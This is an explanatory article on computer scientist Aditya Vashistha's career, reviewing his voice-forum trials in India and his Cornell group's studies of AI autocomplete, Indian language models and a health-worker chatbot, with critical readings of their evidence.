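# Aditya Vashistha: career and research, from voice forums in India to AI at Cornell

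## Who is Aditya Vashistha, and how did he get from Microsoft Research India to Cornell?

Aditya Vashistha is a computer scientist and an assistant professor of information science at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, where he leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative. He designs and studies computing systems for people the industry tends to overlook: people on low incomes, people who cannot read, disabled people, and communities outside the West. He worked on telephone services in the first part of his career and has worked increasingly on artificial intelligence since the early 2020s.

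Readers who follow AI are most likely to know Vashistha from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, a study he wrote with Dhruv Agarwal and Mor Naaman. Other research on AI and culture cites it, including *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026). In *Safe AI vs. Fair AI with Cornell University's Professor Aditya Vashistha*, an Infosys Knowledge Institute interview for a business audience, he discussed how safe AI and fair AI differ and what the difference means for marginalised communities.

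### Computing for people offline

His work belongs to two research fields. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them. Information and communication technologies and development (ICTD) is research on computing for poor or poorly connected communities. HCI researchers can often assume that a user reads, owns a smartphone and has a data connection, but ICTD researchers usually can't.

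Vashistha (2019) reported in his dissertation, *Social Computing for Social Good in Low-Resource Environments*, that 45% of people in developing countries and 20% in the least developed ones used the internet in 2018, compared with more than 80% in developed countries. India and Pakistan alone had nearly 1.1 billion people offline. About 70% of people in the two countries had access to a mobile phone, but most of those phones were simple models with little use beyond calls. Low literacy kept 26% of adults in India and 42% in Pakistan from using text on a screen. Voice assistants such as Siri did not solve this problem, because speech recognition did not yet cover most South Asian languages.

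ICTD researchers therefore turned to interactive voice response (IVR), the technology behind the recorded phone menus at banks and airlines. A computer answers the call, plays recorded prompts, and takes key presses or speech as input. Researchers used IVR to build voice forums, where people can record messages and listen to those of others through an ordinary phone call. Callers don't need an internet connection or the ability to read, and a toll-free number makes the call free for them.

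For some years, it was unclear whether callers should speak their commands or press keys. Spoken commands worked better in an early trial with health workers in Pakistan. Later studies favoured keys or found little difference, and key presses became the standard, as Vashistha and Raza (2021) recount in *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities*.

Two Indian voice forums came before his own. Avaaj Otalo let farmers in Gujarat ask one another and experts questions, hear announcements and replay radio programmes. On CGNet Swara, rural callers report local news and grievances. Moderators check these reports before publishing them by phone and on the web.

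### Microsoft Research India and the doctorate

Vashistha's first two papers in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Aditya Vashistha*), both from 2010, are about protecting digital video against copying. He had turned to voice forums by June 2012, when Vashistha and Thies (2012), in *IVR Junction*, presented a free toolkit for setting them up. Both listed Microsoft Research India as their affiliation. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's school of computer science, also traces the start of his research on voice services to his work with Bill Thies.

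Over the next two years he published with Thies and another Microsoft researcher, Ed Cutrell. Their work covered how to extend a doctor's visit with personal voice messages, how callers should tell an automated phone system where they are, and how to measure the speed and density of Indian road traffic.

In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, Vashistha wrote that he would never have come to graduate school without the support of Thies and Cutrell. He thanked Thies for advice and mentorship, and recalled that Cutrell had urged him to "get the license" to travel any path he chose, evidently meaning the PhD.

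Vashistha did his doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle. Facebook Research's profile *Aditya Vashistha* describes its 2016 fellow as a third-year student, so he began around 2013. Gaetano Borriello advised him for the first two years and co-wrote the paper on Sangeet Swara, the song-sharing voice forum for which Vashistha became known in the field. Borriello died while Vashistha was still a student. Richard Anderson, in whose ICTD laboratory Vashistha worked, became his adviser and chaired his dissertation committee. Vashistha thanked Anderson for advice, encouragement, friendship, resources and freedom.

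Judging by the co-author lists, Thies worked on the voice forums, and Cutrell worked on both the forums and the studies of how blind people with low incomes in India use technology. Anderson co-authored 12 of the 17 papers that dblp lists for 2016 to 2019. They cover mobile payments, privacy, health videos and Respeak, a system that pays people to transcribe recordings by repeating them aloud.

Agha Ali Raza, a computer scientist in Lahore, was working on the same problems in Pakistan. His best-known service, Polly, let callers record a message, distort their voice comically and send the result to friends. It grew from five people in Pakistan in 2012 to 165,000 within a year, according to *The Internet of the Orals* (Vashistha, Saif and Raza, 2019). Raza's next forum, Baang, adopted the caller voting that Vashistha had tried on Sangeet Swara. In 2019, Raza and Vashistha published a joint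 study of the harassment of women on voice forums.

Vashistha's dissertation, finished in 2019, examines why voice forums stay small. Someone has to moderate recordings in languages that software cannot process, someone has to pay for the toll-free calls, and few development organisations have the engineers to set up a service. He offered Sangeet Swara for the first problem, Respeak for the second and IVR Junction for the third. His funders included Microsoft Research, Facebook, the US government's aid agency and CGNet Swara, the forum he had learned from. He gave his final examination talk in June 2019, and by November he was publishing articles as an assistant professor at Cornell.

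### At Cornell

The move changed his role in the research. He is first author of 15 of the 21 papers that dblp lists for 2015 to 2019, excluding his dissertation, and of none of the 24 listed from 2020 to March 2024. This is the usual pattern for a professor in this field, where the student who does most of the work is listed first and the supervisor near the end. Credit for the later findings therefore belongs to a group.

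Nicola Dell of Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, is his most frequent collaborator there. The two knew each other from the ICTD group in Seattle and first published together in 2015. In a 2018 paper, they studied response bias, participants' tendency to give the answer they think the researcher wants, and how hearing other people's opinions alters it. The paper is relevant to almost every field study in this area. Since then they have worked together on teachers in low-income Indian schools and on health workers in India and the United States. His work with Naaman is more recent and concerns AI's effect on writing.

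Doctoral students lead most of the projects. Chinasa T. Okolo studied what community health workers in rural India think of AI tools, and Farhana Shahid studied who sets the rules for content on social media. Rama Adithya Varanasi researched teachers' use of phones and WhatsApp, Sharon Heung researched prejudice against disabled people online, and Agarwal worked on the writing study. Joy Ming, who studied home care workers with Dell and Vashistha, graduated in May 2025, according to a Bluesky post by Vashistha. Ming is now an assistant professor at the University at Buffalo, according to Ming's author page on an anthropology blog.

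Vashistha has continued to work with Microsoft researchers. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for Indian community health workers that he helped to develop with Mohit Jain of Microsoft Research. Vashistha and his student Deepak Varuvel Dennison also worked with Jain and a colleague in Bangalore on *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2026), a study of AI projects in seven countries.

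He teaches "Computing and Global Development" and "Technology for Underserved Communities". More than 550 students had taken his courses when New India Abroad published *Cornell recognizes Aditya Vashistha with faculty award*. He is also faculty director of Hack4Impact, a team of undergraduates who build software for organisations around Ithaca. He helps run a series that prepares PhD students for the job market.

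The Cornell Global AI Initiative brings together researchers from several disciplines to study how AI systems interact with culture, institutions and social inequality around the world. The fullest account of its work is a job advertisement, Cornell University's *Cornell Information Science Postdoctoral Researcher* (2026), posted in March for a position of up to two years under Vashistha's supervision. The researcher was to help run seminars, working groups and symposia, write white papers to shape a research agenda, and publish. The topics include responsible AI, AI and culture, and AI safety, with particular attention to poorer and underserved places. The advertisement describes plans and gives no budget, membership or results.

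### Awards

The Allen School records most of his prizes up to early 2021. In the table below, CHI is the leading conference in HCI, and ASSETS is a conference on computing and accessibility.

| Year | Award | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Best Paper, CHI | Sangeet Swara |
| 2015 | Best Student Paper, ASSETS | Study of social media use by blind people with low incomes in India |
| 2016 | Facebook Graduate Fellowship | Doctoral research on voice-based social media and paid online work |
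| 2017 | Honorable Mention, CHI | Respeak |
| 2019 | William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award | Dissertation |
| 2020 | Google Faculty Research Award | Using AI to combat online harassment of marginalised women |
| 2020–21 | WAGS/ProQuest Innovation in Technology Award | Dissertation |
| 2025 | Best Paper, CHI | Study of data and advocacy in home care work |

Allen School faculty nominate the school's best dissertations of the year for the Chan award, and a small group of them picks the winner, according to the school's *Ph.D. Student Recognition* page. The Western Association of Graduate Schools, a regional body, gives the other dissertation prize to a thesis that presents an innovative technology.

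*Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (Ming, Tolera and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 prize. Vashistha and Dell are among its nine authors. Ming's *CV* lists the award.

Cornell has also given him its $15,000 Faculty Award for Excellence in Research, Teaching, and Service through Diversity. The award grew out of the recommendations of a university task force on faculty diversity, and its first two winners received it in January 2020, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Professors Committed to Diversity Win Inaugural $15,000 Award* (2020). Vashistha won in a later round for his work on technology for underserved communities, much of it in South Asia.

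### How many people has the work reached?

According to the biography for a talk Vashistha gave near the end of his doctorate, his research had led to products that reached an estimated 220,000 people in Africa and South Asia. According to New India Abroad's report on the Cornell award announcement, his innovations had benefited more than 250,000 community health workers, people with low literacy and blind users of social media. Both figures come from him or his university, and neither comes with a breakdown.

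The 220,000 figure is hard to reconstruct from his own research. The deployments Vashistha describes in his dissertation add up to roughly 38,000 people: about 13,000 callers to Sangeet Swara, nearly 25,000 users of services that various organisations built with IVR Junction, and 73 people who transcribed on Respeak. Some people may be counted twice. The rest of the 220,000 presumably used services that other organisations ran with his tools or ideas. Counting them is reasonable, but he is less directly responsible for those services than for trials he ran himself.

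Reach is also a weak measure of use. On a telephone service it is naturally counted in separate callers, so someone who rang once and hung up counts as much as someone who rang every evening for a year. In a 2015 lecture at Washington, *Voice-based Social Computing Platforms in the Developing World*, Vashistha showed that the busiest tenth of CGNet Swara's 18,000 callers made 61% of the calls. Vashistha and Raza acknowledge that most users of Polly dropped it within days, once the novelty had worn off.

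"Benefiting" is a stronger claim than "reached", and a headcount is not enough to support it. Supporting it would require evidence of what callers gained that they would otherwise have gone without, and of whether some ended up worse off.

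## How did his voice forums work, and what did the trials show?

The trials of Sangeet Swara, Respeak and IVR Junction provide some of that evidence. Each system was designed to overcome one of the three obstacles that kept voice forums small, and they succeeded to very different degrees.

### Moderating recordings

Moderating a voice forum takes time because moderators can't skim recordings. CGNet Swara and another large Indian forum, Mobile Vaani, each employed 10 to 15 full-time moderators to review every submission, according to Vashistha and Raza. In *Sangeet Swara*, Vashistha, Cutrell and colleagues gave the job to callers instead. Reddit and similar websites already ranked text by users' votes, but no one had used votes to decide what callers to a voice forum heard next. The team built the service around songs, poems and jokes because entertainment had drawn people on low incomes to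 new technology before.

A call began with eight seconds of folk music and a greeting in Hindi. By pressing keys, callers could check how their own posts ranked, record a new one of up to a minute, listen to other people's, or go to a specific post by entering its five-digit number. Those who chose to listen heard the top-ranked post first, so that every call included at least one good recording. Other posts followed, and a recorded voice announced the rank of each. Callers had to press "like" or "dislike" before moving on, though they could vote partway through a post and skip the rest. Each caller could vote only once per post.

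The system turned these votes into a rank. Ranking by the share of likes alone would put a post with one like and no dislikes above a post with 99 likes and one dislike. Sangeet Swara therefore used a formula that Reddit applies to comments, the lower bound of the Wilson score interval. It gives a cautious estimate of the share of all listeners who would like the post, given the votes so far:

rank score = [p + z²/2n − z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)] / (1 + z²/n)

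Here p is the share of likes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% confidence interval. A post with 8 likes and 2 dislikes scores about 0.49. A post with 80 likes and 20 dislikes has the same share of likes but scores about 0.71, because more votes make that share more certain. A post with one like and no dislikes scores 0.21.

This caution creates a problem for contributors. If callers heard posts in rank order, a new recording would start near the bottom, few people would reach it, and it might never collect the votes it needed to rise. The system therefore used a separate formula to choose what to play after the top post:

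playback priority = U/(U + D) × (1 − 0.333)^(U + D)

U is the number of likes and D the number of dislikes. Every post starts with one like, which gives it a priority of 0.67. With 8 likes and 2 dislikes, its priority is about 0.014. Each further vote cuts the second factor by a third, so the number of votes soon matters far more than whether they are likes or dislikes. A post with five likes and no dislikes (0.13) plays after one with a like and a dislike (0.22). After the opening post, then, callers mostly heard recordings that few people had voted on, which was fair to contributors but gave listeners a lot of untested material.

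The team advertised the service with one message, which stayed up on CGNet Swara for two days. Over the next 11 weeks, 1,521 people made 25,381 calls and recorded 5,376 posts. They cast about 140,000 votes, or 26 per post, and more than two-thirds were dislikes.

In one of several tests of callers' judgement, Vashistha and colleagues asked regular callers to sort the top 50 posts by type (song, joke, poem or other) and by the speaker's gender. On each question, the majority answer matched a researcher's for 49 of the 50 posts (98%). This is a good result under favourable conditions, since all 50 recordings were audible and each received at least 33 judgements.

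To test whether the callers' ranking reflected quality, three researchers listened to pairs of songs without knowing their ranks and picked the better one. When one song came from the top 20 and the other from the bottom 10, the researchers' majority choice agreed with the ranking in nine pairs out of ten. When the second song came from the middle of the ranking, they agreed in only six out of ten, barely better than chance, and the researchers disagreed more among themselves. The ranking evidently reflected the difference between good and bad songs, but there is little sign that it reflected the difference between good and average ones.

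Callers had mixed opinions of the ranking. Of the 126 who answered a question about it, 35% generally thought that good posts ranked higher, 29% were dissatisfied, and the rest were neutral or hard to classify. Some complained that people pressed any key to get to the next post. Others did not understand why the ranks they heard jumped from 2,511 to 3,303 and then to 1,127, because they did not know that rank and playback order were separate.

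The votes also reflected more than quality. Women recorded 20 of the top 50 posts but only about 2% of a random sample. The team linked this to the attention and flattery men gave female contributors.

### Paying for the calls

Running Sangeet Swara on a free line for seven weeks cost about $3,000. The team then moved it to an ordinary number that cost callers one or two cents a minute. Callers recorded pleas to keep the service free. Use fell steeply and died out within four weeks.

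The sums were small but not trivial. The busiest tenth of callers made 70% of the calls, about 117 each. At an average of five minutes per call, each of them would have paid roughly $6 to $12. Callers with jobs had a median income of $80 a month, and more than half of all callers were students. Vashistha and colleagues called the result "almost akin to an 'impossibility proof'" for forums funded by such callers. That is a little strong for one trial, which could not distinguish callers who were unable to pay from those unwilling to pay for something they had been getting free.

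The team next tried a richer group, urban college students, with an English-language version of Sangeet Swara called Talent Hunt. The students paid for their own calls, and each week for six weeks a caller with a top-ranked post won a smartphone. The service drew 11,751 callers but only 368 posts, and use stopped once the team had given away the last phone. The phones cost $1,517, more than the estimated $1,305 that all the callers spent on airtime. The prizes also distorted the voting. For ten of the top-rated posts, 99.5% of the votes came from people who had jumped directly to the post by its number, usually to support a friend. Contestants had canvassed for votes in classrooms and at a wedding.

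In the introduction to his dissertation, Vashistha credits Sangeet Swara with 53,000 calls from 13,000 callers over eight months. These totals can mislead because they combine the two trials. Talent Hunt accounted for more than half of the calls and nearly nine-tenths of the callers.

Since neither group would pay to keep a forum going, he looked for work that callers could do by phone. He chose transcription, which sold for several dollars per minute of audio. Google's speech recognition software got only about half the words right on the noisy, accented recordings he used. But a person can often understand such a recording and repeat it clearly into a phone, and the software transcribes the repetition much more accurately.

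Respeak uses this idea. It cuts a recording at natural pauses into pieces of three to six seconds and sends each piece to several people. They listen, repeat the words aloud to the speech recogniser, check the text it produces, and submit it. Respeak then lines up the versions word by word and keeps the majority word in each position. In one example from the dissertation, the phrase "is not as rosy" came back as "its not at rosy", "is not as rose" and "is as rosy". No version was right, but merging them gave the correct phrase. Merging works as long as people's errors differ, but it does not help if everyone mishears the same name.

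Laboratory tests with 24 people shaped the design. Errors rose sharply for audio pieces longer than five seconds. People made errors in 17% of words when they heard the pieces in order and 32% when they heard them shuffled. They spoke at 161 words a minute but typed on a phone at 19.

Vashistha tested three versions. BSpeak was an adaptation for blind users, and ReCall worked through ordinary phone calls.

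| | Respeak | BSpeak | ReCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 students and staff at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay | 24 blind people in Bangalore | 24 rural residents |
| Phone needed | Smartphone | Smartphone with screen reader | Any phone |
| Length of trial | One month | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Accuracy of one person's text | 76% | 62% | 73% |
| Accuracy after merging | 89% (five versions) | 87% (eleven versions) | 85% (eleven versions) |
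| Expected pay per hour | 76 rupees | 36 rupees | 36 rupees |

His summary of the project gives an average accuracy of about 70% for individuals and over 90% after merging. Only the best result from the student trial matches the second figure. ReCall, the version that voice forum callers could use, got about one word in seven wrong. Phone lines degrade sound, and ReCall's users had to check their text by listening to a synthetic voice, which many found hard to follow.

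The work was popular. ReCall's users completed nearly 29,000 tasks and earned a total of 20,500 rupees ($310). Vashistha said the hourly rate was comparable to the average wage in India. Some of the blind participants said they had earned money for the first time.

Vashistha also reports that one minute of work on ReCall could pay for eight minutes of calls to a voice forum. This is a calculation, and it runs as follows:

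- Transcribing one minute of Hindi audio cost $1.86, made up of payments to eleven workers and their airtime.
- Transcription companies charged $4.99 on average, which would leave a profit of $3.13.
- Divided among the eleven workers, the profit comes to about 19 rupees each, enough for 117 minutes of calls at India's average rate of 0.16 rupees a minute.
- Each worker needed about 15 minutes to get through one minute of audio, so each minute of work earned 7.8 minutes of calls.

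The answer falls to 1.4 minutes at the regular call rate of 0.60 rupees a minute and rises to 46 with an unlimited calling plan. The selling price is a weaker assumption than the call price. Vashistha left two quotes of 25 cents or less out of his average because those companies expected customers to correct the errors themselves, but a customer who bought text with one word in seven wrong would have to correct errors too. The calculation also leaves out the cost of servers and staff, and he had no paying customers to test it on.

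Ten ReCall users tried the two services together for 15 minutes. When their free time on Sangeet Swara ran out, they had to complete tasks to continue. All ten completed at least two tasks, and seven were comfortable switching between the services. So the arrangement is usable, but the proceeds had not yet funded a forum.

### Copying a service elsewhere

IVR Junction addressed the difficulty of setting up a voice forum and the cost of calling one. Organisations usually had to install telephone software on Linux and run a web server, which most charities could not do. A forum also tended to have one phone number in one place, so callers elsewhere paid long-distance rates.

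Vashistha and Thies replaced the central server with an ordinary Windows laptop and a phone modem in each location. In their example, a farmer calls a local number in Jaipur and records a question. The laptop there uploads the recording to a private area on YouTube, where a moderator listens to it and approves it. The question then appears online, and a file-sharing service such as Dropbox copies it to the laptops in other offices. A caller in Delhi can hear it and record a reply, which travels back the same way. Both people pay only for a local call.

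The laptops exchange files whenever they have a connection, so the service can survive power cuts and internet failures. The equipment fits in a backpack, so an organisation can move it before a flood or a police raid. The code was free, but in 2012 a laptop cost about $500 and a modem $100. The system also needed commercial telephone software, whose maker would not let the authors publish a price quote.

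The best-documented use was in Somaliland, a self-governing region of Somalia where fewer than 5% of people had internet access and 37% of adults could read. Members of parliament in the capital had trouble reaching rural voters except through partisan media. On a forum called Ila Dhageyso, politicians and citizens could leave messages for one another, and the system also posted these on YouTube for Somalilanders abroad. Vashistha reports that people recorded more than 4,300 messages in five months. This is evidence of demand, but not that politicians acted on what they heard or that trust in them grew.

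Other organisations used the toolkit for Voice of America news bulletins during the war in Mali and for a spoken petition after a gang rape in Delhi. Services built with it received 110,000 calls, so of the three systems, IVR Junction has the best record of use by other organisations. But the other obstacles remained. Moderators still had to approve each message, and Ila Dhageyso was free to callers because the president's communications office and the region's largest phone company supported it.

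### Blind callers and women

Sangeet Swara's designers had not planned for blind users or advertised to them. When the service asked regular callers to say something about themselves, 53 of the 204 survey participants (26%) mentioned that they were blind. Vashistha considers this a conservative figure because other blind participants may not have mentioned it. The survey reached only people who had called at least ten times, so it cannot be used to estimate the share among all callers. According to the call logs, these 53 people were 3.5% of callers but made 19% of the calls and recorded about 25% of the posts.

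To find out why, he studied their call logs and survey answers, a sample of 100 posts, and 13 interviews. Smartphones were expensive, and many blind people in India struggled with the English speech of screen readers. Sangeet Swara required only a basic phone and spoken Hindi, and it was the first social media service 95% of these users had used. They made friends in distant states, swapped general knowledge questions and sang about Braille. One man said a friend he had told about the service called to thank him, saying, "You have given me a new life." The main difficulty was sharing posts, which required callers to read and forward a text message.

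Women had a very different experience, and few took part. To find out why, Vashistha had three coders listen to all 5,361 recordings in the data set, about 67 hours of audio. They noted each speaker's apparent gender, the type of content and whether the post was aimed at women. The coders agreed closely on a trial batch of 100 posts, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Vashistha then compared how men and women had voted, and surveyed ten men and eight women by phone.

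Of the 450 contributors whose gender he could establish, only 31 (7%) were women. Men recorded 98% of the 171 flirtatious posts and all of the 104 threatening and 109 abusive ones. Women were the targets of 166 of the flirtatious posts, more than five for every woman who contributed. Some men demanded phone numbers or repeatedly declared their love, and became abusive when women ignored them. Men blackmailed a few women who had shared their phone numbers, threatening to publish the numbers if the women stopped talking to them, and in some cases did publish them. One woman said, "When I could not tolerate the misbehavior, I left the service."

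The original paper on Sangeet Swara described the vast majority of posts as respectful and mentioned 22 abusive ones, which the team had deleted. The later count of abusive posts was five times as high. Community voting did not solve the problem. Women gave abusive posts 15 dislikes for every like, but men gave them only about three, barely more than the 2.7 they gave posts in general. Men cast nearly all the votes, so their tolerance of abusive posts determined the ranking. People also often voted for their own side in arguments.

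Harassment was probably only one of the reasons for women's absence. Women in South Asia were 38% less likely than men to own a phone, and they made up only 10% to 15% of users or contributors on comparable forums in India, Pakistan and Somaliland. The researchers could not reach women who had never called or identify those who listened without recording. But harassment helped keep women away because Sangeet Swara spread by word of mouth, and most women stopped recommending it to female friends and relatives. Some men who used the service also forbade the women in their families to call.

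Vashistha proposed several remedies. The recorded prompts were all in a man's voice, so the system could offer a choice of voices, and the prompts could explicitly invite women. Women could earn extra free airtime for posting, and the system could give men's and women's votes equal weight overall. Callers could elect moderators and set their own rules. Many women asked for a forum of their own.

He also saw problems with some of these ideas. Men might pose as women to earn airtime. A filter that disguised the speaker's voice could protect women, but it could also hide harassers, and using it might suggest that the speaker was a woman. On a women-only forum, software could detect men who recorded messages, but men who only listened and voted would be much harder to keep out. He suggested asking all callers to speak before letting them in. The dissertation includes no trial of these remedies.

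## What has his Cornell group found about AI and the people it serves badly?

Sangeet Swara worked much better for some callers than for others, which its designers learned only after launching it. At Cornell, Vashistha and his students look for similar differences in AI systems by running controlled experiments, auditing the output of models, and interviewing users. Only the experiments can show that AI caused a change in what people did. Audits reveal patterns in a model's output but not how those patterns affect people, and interviews can explain an experience but not show how common it is.

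### Writing with AI suggestions

The group's best-known experiment tested autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. All had lived in one country their whole lives. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions, and the rest to write without them.

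Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. When a participant paused for a tenth of a second, the system showed up to ten suggested words in grey. Participants could press Tab to accept them or keep typing to dismiss them. The researchers gave the model the topic but not the writer's nationality. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

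The suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. The difference between the two savings was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Americans wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. But this measure divides by the number of accepted suggestions, and Indians accepted more of them (25% of those shown, against 19%), which lowers their score. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

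They also report that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of texts and Americans in 59.4%. They call the gap significant, but they ran the test on 100 resamples of the same texts. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups than for others.

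The evidence on style is stronger. To compare texts, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote without AI and 0.54 when both used it.

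Some of this rise has nothing to do with the West, since texts by people from the same country also became more alike. This is expected when about half the words come from one model. To see which group had moved further, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. AI moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but both shifts are small.

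Indians also relied more on the AI, which supplied 53% of their final text, compared with 42% of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this difference is part of the finding, because cultures differ in how much they trust AI. That is a fair reply if the question is what happens in practice, but it leaves open whether Indians' and Americans' writing would have changed equally if they had used the AI equally.

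The significance test for the rise in similarity scores treats 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, though only 118 people wrote them, so the result looks more certain than it is. Another objection is that some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores whatever their topic, as Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They list this experiment among the studies that use the measure, but they see the main risk in studies that track texts over time or compare texts of unequal length, and here the four groups wrote texts of similar length.

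In another test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess each writer's country. It guessed correctly for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "India" every time would have scored 55%. The emails didn't require mentioning festivals or film stars, so losing such references can't easily explain the drop. Corrected grammar did not explain the convergence either, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

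Two texts about biryani illustrate the change. One Indian participant, writing without AI, described making the dish in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with AI, praised its "rich flavors and spices" and said it "melts in my mouth". The researchers saw such phrases as an outsider's view of Indian food. Because different people wrote the two texts, the comparison doesn't show what the second writer would have written without AI.

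The experiment also covered only India and the United States, and Indians who do paid tasks on an English-language website may know American culture better than most Indians do. Each person wrote only a few short texts in one session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or carries over to longer work. The model they used is also now old.

An independent experiment supports the basic effect but suggests that it can go in either direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. The workers wrote the first email without an AI draft. They could start from a direct AI draft for one of the other two, and from an indirect, apologetic one for the other. The researchers registered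 their hypotheses in advance and counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words.

Both groups moved towards the style of the draft. Japanese participants moved most with the direct draft, and Americans most with the indirect one. The pull towards American norms therefore depends on a model's default style, and the models wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. The shifts were probably larger than in everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style.

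### Do Indian models fit India better?

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), including Vashistha, examined whether models built for India reflect its values and customs better than global models do. They audited six models that developers had trained or adapted for Indian languages and six global ones. They compared the models' answers with surveys of public values and tested the models on questions about customs, which local people had written or checked.

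To measure opinions, they took 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ and calculated each model's tilt:

tilt = [S(model, India) − S(model, US)] / [1 − S(India, US)]

S is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two sets of answers match. A positive tilt means the model is closer to Indian opinion, and a negative tilt means it is closer to American opinion. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India when asked the questions in their original English. Sarvam-M, the best performer among them, had an average tilt of −0.22.

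One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, while 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose that answer. So a model can be classed as closer to American opinion because its answer is more emphatic than either public's. It is also debatable whether a model should be more favourable to military rule because many Indians are.

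Indian training did not reliably add knowledge of customs either. When told only that a scene took place in India, Sarvam-M answered 35% of etiquette questions correctly, barely above chance, compared with 61% for Mistral 3.1, the model its developers had started from. The test had only 29 Indian questions, so the gap is seven or eight questions. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. Most of the Indian models were trained on small or machine-translated datasets, on top of a base model trained on far more Western text.

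The researchers also ran a writing experiment with 115 Indians. Texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to unassisted Indian writing than texts written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559). When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, an American custom for the Fourth of July. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still produced stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

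The unassisted group had 24 people and the GPT-4o group had 36, the same sizes as the Indian groups in the earlier autocomplete experiment. The team may have reused the texts from that experiment. If so, this study extends the earlier one and is not an independent replication.

The weakness may extend beyond India. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) summarises a study in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that also found no consistent link between a model's language ability and its fit with local values.

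A newer audit, *TALES* (2026), complicates the explanation that models lack data. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, including Vashistha, recruited 108 people from 71 Indian regions to check 540 stories by six models. The annotators found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. That figure includes errors of spelling, grammar and logic as well as cultural failures such as clichés and mistaken customs. In a preliminary study, a participant objected to a story that described khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast.

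The researchers then turned the errors into factual questions. The models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. The models evidently contained much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when writing a story, so more data about India may not be enough to prevent such errors.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026), a small independent test of Claude and Gemini, found a milder problem. The 54 texts the models generated in three Indian literary traditions were closer to authentic examples of the right tradition than to those of the other two, but they also resembled one another. Texts from Hindi, Tamil or Bengali prompts scored as less authentic than those from English prompts. Some of that drop may come from the measurement, because Rathore used an embedding model designed for English and compared the results with English translations.

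### A chatbot for health workers

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who provide basic health services in their communities after three to four weeks of initial training. Earlier studies, including work by Vashistha's student Chinasa Okolo, found that ASHAs knew little about AI and tended to rely on it too much.

In 2024, Ramjee and colleagues gave ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot, to 20 ASHAs and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them in Rajasthan. The bot searches documents curated by doctors and uses GPT-4 to write an answer in Hindi. If it finds nothing relevant, it tells the ASHA and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. Once at least three agree on an answer, the bot sends it to the ASHA. Before the trial, one doctor judged 94% of a sample of the bot's answers accurate, and another judged 85% of a different sample accurate.

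Over 107 days, the ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. One woman sent 555 of them and two sent none. About 59% of the messages were taps on follow-up questions the bot suggested, so the ASHAs asked fewer questions of their own than the total suggests. The human backup hardly worked. The bot forwarded 264 questions to nurse-midwives, who often ignored its requests and agreed on answers to only 19. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the answer elsewhere.

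In interviews, ASHAs said they valued being able to ask the bot basic or embarrassing questions without being scolded. One had mixed up the vaccines for two babies, and the bot told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. "I was relaxed," she said. Otherwise, she said, she would have gone back to the children's homes again and again to make sure they were well. Ramjee and colleagues offer this as an example of the bot's value, but it also shows a health worker giving up follow-up visits after a medical error because a chatbot had reassured her.

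The team had no comparison group and interviewed only people who had used the bot several times. The trial shows that some ASHAs found the bot useful and trusted it, but it does not show that they gave better care.

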